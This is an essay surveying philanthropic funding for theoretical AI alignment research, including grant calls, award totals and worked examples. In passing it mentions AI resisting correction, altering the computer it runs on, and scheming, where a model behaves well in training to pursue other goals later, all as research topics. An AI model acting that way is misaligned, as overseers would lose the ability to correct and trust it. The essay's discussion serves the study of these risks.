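In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, held a peer-reviewed competition for AI safety research. It awarded MIRI $250,000 for a project led by Benja Fallenstein. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*, the team planned to build toy models and look for "formal foundations", but did not promise experiments on real systems.

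One aim was a better model of an AI with no incentive to resist correction by its programmers. Another was a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. The usual mathematics treats an agent as separate from its environment, like someone playing a video game, so it ignores the possibility of an AI altering the computer it runs on. The team also wanted to know how an AI could identify the things its goals refer to if it described the world differently from the people who wrote the goals.

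The proposal compared this work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's rocket equation of 1903, which he derived long before anyone reached space. In ideal conditions, a rocket's gain in speed is

Δ*v* = *u* × ln(*m*₀/*m*₁),

where *u* is the speed of the exhaust and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the rocket's mass with and without its fuel. Reaching orbit takes roughly 9.4 km/s. If the exhaust leaves at 3 km/s, *m*₀/*m*₁ has to be about 23, so about 96% of the rocket must be fuel. That leaves very little for the engines, tanks and cargo, and it is a good reason to build rockets in stages and drop the empty ones. An engineer could work all this out without a rocket to test.

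The comparison makes alignment theory look slightly better grounded than it is. Tsiolkovsky could start from Newton's laws, which people had been testing for two centuries. Theorists who study idealised agents have no such laws, so they run a greater risk of proving correct theorems about the wrong thing.

### The 2021 call for work on deep learning

Open Philanthropy's call of late 2021 was much narrower. It was for "projects working with deep learning systems", with proposals due on 10 January 2022. Beckstead and Bergal, who set out the thinking behind it, focused on scenarios in which companies build advanced AI from large neural networks. Applicants had to fit one of four research directions:

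- measuring and forecasting risks;
- improving the feedback that people give to AI systems in training;
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network;
- making AI systems truthful and honest.

Open Philanthropy let anyone apply, including researchers with no institution, for up to $1 million over two years. In two to five pages, applicants had to describe the steps they planned, the outcome they hoped for, and how that outcome would help prevent the failures that worried the foundation. Open Philanthropy promised to examine that last explanation critically. Grantees had to send a three-page report every six months.

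Applicants did not strictly have to propose experiments, since they only had to outline "any experiments you want to run". A theorem about neural networks might have qualified, but theorists would have found little encouragement in the four directions. The clearest opening was under honesty, where a project could develop definitions and concepts useful to machine-learning researchers. MIRI's work on idealised agents had no obvious place, which followed from the foundation's forecast about how companies would build advanced AI. That forecast has held up well, but it doesn't explain why the call had no direction for learning theory, which is also about neural networks.

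Published totals for the awards differ. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* first gave $14,459,002. Open Philanthropy raised this to $15,700,072 in March 2024, and a Good Ventures publication with the same title gives $16,604,737 as of May 2025. All three figures carry the same award date, April 2022, and appear to be successive versions of one total, so adding them together would probably count the same awards more than once.

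The list of recipients also changed. The first and latest versions both name 24 people, but in the latest, four academics replace four people without an institution. One of the new academics was Surya Ganguli, who later won an Alignment Project grant with Eva Silverstein. In the latest version, eight recipients work on honesty, seven on feedback, six on interpretability, two on measuring risks and one on something else.

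### Where theory fitted in the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy made more room for theory in its next big call, *Request for Proposals* (2025), which announced about $40 million over five months for technical safety research, with more available if the applications were good enough. Most grants would be between $50,000 and $5 million. The first application was only 300 words long, and the foundation expected to answer within two weeks. It described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand, and encouraged people to apply even if they weren't sure their project fitted.

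It listed 21 research areas, starring eight favourites and marking three with a dagger to warn of a "high bar". Every project had to study large language models or produce insights that might plausibly carry over to them. The detailed rules were in a separate guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), and differed from area to area. Four areas mattered most to theorists:

| Area | Status | What the applicant had to show | Experiments |
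|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating rare misbehaviour | Favourite | No special eligibility rule | Preferred, to check estimates |
| Inductive biases of training | Ordinary | Realistic assumptions that could apply to language models | Claims had to be checked against real networks |
| Conceptual work, including the nature of agency | High bar | Deep knowledge of earlier work; a strong record, for research on agency | Preferred for research on agency |
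| New "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence | High bar | A strong record, relevant expertise and a tractable problem | Some chance of real-world feedback |

The first two made up a group called "Trust from first principles". Open Philanthropy justified this group using the examples of rockets, which MIRI had also used, and nuclear power plants. It argued that people trust both because of "validated theories" and not just trial and error. It also thought that many current safety methods would fail once AI systems could outsmart their overseers, and that replacing those methods would require a more principled theory of how such systems behave.

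However, the foundation preferred experiments wherever they could answer the question. It favored theory for questions that testing could settle only by searching every possible input or output, and it expected such questions to become more important as AI improved.

### Failures too rare to count

Rare misbehaviour illustrates those limits. If a model does something terrible on one input in a billion, random tests will almost certainly miss it. Open Philanthropy wanted ways to estimate the probability of such behaviour from the model's internal workings, building on a paper by Wu and Hilton.

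*Importance sampling*, a common approach, tests suspicious inputs more often than they occur in use and then corrects for the difference. If testers make one kind of input 1,000 times as common, they count each failure on it as a thousandth of a failure. This works only if they can find the kind of input that causes failures. Open Philanthropy was more interested in *activation extrapolation*, which uses the pattern of a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how often the model would reach a dangerous state.

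In an invented case, a model misbehaves when some internal score goes above 6. On ordinary inputs the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chance of exceeding 6 is about 1 in a billion, and a few thousand inputs are enough to estimate the curve. But if the standard deviation is really 1.1, the chance is about 25 times higher. The bell curve may also be the wrong shape far from the middle, where nobody has any data.

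Open Philanthropy therefore preferred projects that first tried their methods on events common enough to count by brute force. This kind of validation suits theorists because it doesn't require a robot or a dangerous model. It would expose many bad methods, but it can't establish that a method accurate for events with a probability of 1 in a million will still be accurate at 1 in a trillion.

### What training tends to produce

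An *inductive bias* is a tendency of training to produce one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. Open Philanthropy wanted to know which inductive biases make neural networks work on unfamiliar inputs, and whether these biases make *scheming* likely, in which a model behaves well in training in order to pursue some other goal later. Open Philanthropy thought that people had argued about scheming for years without strong theoretical support.

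It warned applicants to take account of the "no free lunch" theorem. Suppose a system has to learn a yes-or-no rule for eight inputs and its training covers five of them. Eight rules still fit the data, since each of the other three inputs could be a yes or a no. On any unseen input, four of these rules give yes and four give no, so every learner's accuracy on unseen inputs, averaged over the eight rules, is 50%. Networks do much better than that in practice, so an explanation of their success has to include something about real-world data.

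Worst-case theory also gives very weak guarantees. A classical bound on the gap between a system's error in training and its error on new examples is roughly √(*d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of training examples and *d* measures the system's flexibility. For a typical neural network, *d* is at least about the number of weights. With 100 million weights and a million examples, the bound is about 10, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work on improving such guarantees even though it wasn't directly about dangerous AI.

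The call barred theorists from relying heavily on assumptions that would fail in realistic conditions, and required them to check that real networks didn't commonly violate their claims. Ideally, they would test their ideas regularly, first in toy models and then in language models as early as possible. A proposal could still include an idealised first theorem if the applicant had a believable route from there to real systems.

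### Conceptual work and the missing area

Open Philanthropy was much less welcoming to people still looking for the right concepts. It said that conceptual research had "exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that it might not be able to tell useful proposals from useless ones. It advised anyone considering more than one area to choose another. After the MIRI reviews, this was a candid admission, and it probably saved some applicants time. But a high bar doesn't help a funder that can't judge the work, unless reputation is a good guide to which ideas will succeed. Open Philanthropy gave nearly the same warning about more transparent model architectures, an engineering topic, so it wasn't simply prejudiced against theory.

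It offered three- or six-month planning grants for moonshots, which applicants could use to develop a full proposal, consult advisers and find partners. These grants could suit a theorist who had a promising idea but no plan yet.

None of the 21 areas was for proofs about scalable oversight, which would be one of the main subjects of UK AISI's call a few months later. Open Philanthropy mentioned debate mainly as something for experimenters to stress-test. It acknowledged that the list favoured subjects its evaluators knew, and expected to fund a few projects on other subjects. According to Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin*, which copies the foundation's grant record, Open Philanthropy recommended Aaronson's three-year, $1.65 million grant in May 2025, the month after the main deadline. Whether or not that grant came through the call, a less famous complexity theorist could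 reasonably have concluded from the list that the call was not meant for them.

When UK AISI launched its fund that July, the forum post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* called its agenda "surprisingly theoretical".

### Game theory at the Cooperative AI Foundation

The Cooperative AI Foundation supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Game theorists have studied cooperation for decades, so they need to explain their work less here than in a general call on AI safety. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) listed 12 grants worth about $3.1 million. Theory received between a fifth and somewhat over a third of the money, depending on how one counts projects that combine theory with simulations.

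One of the two largest grants, $500,000 from 2021 to 2025, helped Vincent Conitzer set up a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University to study the decision theory and game theory of advanced AI agents. Joseph Halpern of Cornell received $123,682 to develop a useful definition of intent, including the shared intent of a group. The foundation reasoned that agents can't pursue a joint aim without some view of what the others intend. It did not mention an experiment in its summary of his project, so it evidently did not require one from every grantee.

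Matthias Gerstgrasser and David Parkes at Harvard received $140,000 to study situations in which one agent, the leader, commits itself before the others act. Such commitment can help the agents cooperate. For example, two agents might each decide whether to pay 3 units into a project, where every payment gives both of them 2 units. Paying always leaves an agent 1 unit worse off than not paying, so neither pays, although each would gain 1 unit if both did. If one agent first commits to paying exactly when the other does, the other gets 1 unit by paying and nothing by refusing, so it pays. Gerstgrasser and Parkes planned to develop theory and learning algorithms and try them in simulated economies.

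Ariel Procaccia, also at Harvard, received $233,264 to study ways to align an AI system with a group of people who disagree. One of his two approaches scores each policy by multiplying everyone's utilities together. If one person reports every utility as ten times larger, every policy's score rises tenfold and the ranking stays the same. The method therefore doesn't need to compare how strong different people's preferences are. He planned to evaluate how hard the calculations were and what people thought of the resulting behaviour.

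### Schmidt Sciences' turn towards experiments

Schmidt Sciences, which also backed the Alignment Project, held its own call for proposals with a deadline of 17 May 2026. Applicants could request either up to $1 million or $1 million to $5 million, sometimes more, over one to three years. Schmidt Sciences (2026) said that staff and outside reviewers would judge each proposal as a whole, considering its rigour, impact, feasibility, team, cost and fit with the research agenda. It preferred collaborations between several laboratories, which are less common in theoretical work than in experimental work.

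Schmidt Sciences didn't require experiments, but it warned that proposals often failed because they had vague methods instead of "concrete activities, experiments, analyses, and baselines". It also asked applicants to say what people would learn if the project failed, which for a theorist could be a counterexample.

In its agenda *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), Schmidt Sciences asked which theoretical predictions about inductive biases hold in practice and where they break down. This is a request to test theory more than to produce it. Schmidt Sciences was more explicit about the oversight of superhuman systems, saying that most such work had been theoretical and that it wanted to encourage experiments now that models were capable enough to make them useful.

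Irving was less optimistic about debate experiments that summer because models still couldn't sustain long debates. Schmidt Sciences did clearly leave room for complexity theorists in one area. It asked which kinds of problem have answers that are easy to check even when they are hard to find, as with a sudoku, and what limits on risk a weaker overseer could reliably establish.

### How much money theory received

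Estimates of philanthropic spending on alignment differ enormously, mainly because they count different things. For 2024 there are at least three figures for Open Philanthropy alone:

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | About $12 million | Technical alignment and oversight projects |
| LessWrong analysis | $28 million | Technical AI safety grants |
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million | Technical safety, security and building up the field |

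Transformer gave its estimate in a short news story without listing the grants behind it, so readers can't check how it separated alignment from other safety work. According to Longterm Wiki (2026), the LessWrong analysis found that 68% of the $28 million went to evaluations and benchmarks. The remaining $9 million or so is close to Transformer's figure. The $168 million comes from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) and covers much more than research.

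None of these figures separates theory from experiments. If hardly any of the evaluation grants were theoretical, theory received at most about $9 million of the $28 million, and presumably far less, because that $9 million also had to cover interpretability and other experimental work. Grant records also change (the total for the 2021 call grew by 15% in three years), some funders don't publish all their grants, and a three-year grant may be counted entirely in its first year.

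Other philanthropies have grown since then. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $20 million to $40 million. These amounts cover whole portfolios, with no separate amount for theory.

### Coefficient Giving's large bets in 2026

Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2025 and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. Two of its best-known grants in 2025 went to organisations centred on theory or mathematics. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute that would encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

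Together the two grants amount to at most 17% of the year's expected total. This figure only approximates theory's share, because Resolution will also run experiments and other theorists have grants too. According to Resolution, $52 million of its grant depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. Without that part, the two grants come to $118 million, still about ten times Transformer's estimate for all of Open Philanthropy's alignment and oversight projects in 2024.

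Resolution's main reason for investing in theory now is that AI systems can do much of the work, a reason that did not appear in the 2025 call. Tsimerman's reason was closer to the traditional one. He said in Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* that "We don't have the right ideas yet to make a safe superintelligence", and that mathematicians are used to working without knowing the answer. His Mathematical AI Safety Institute will hold its first full research semester in January 2027 and plans to publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would be too slow. Hemmadi (2026) reported that the institute wants "precise, robust, and reusable methods" for quantifying AI risks.

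Coefficient Giving approved Tsimerman's grant 12 days after their first conversation. In 2016, Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours on MIRI's research before the foundation made a grant one-twentieth the size. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. That helps theorists whom a grantmaker already trusts, but those without such a contact still depend on open calls. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is an open call, but it is for people who want to start ambitious new organisations, so it does not suit a professor with a single problem to solve. A more suitable call may come later, since MATS's *Coefficient Giving* says that trainees on the technical safety team may help draft a future request for proposals.
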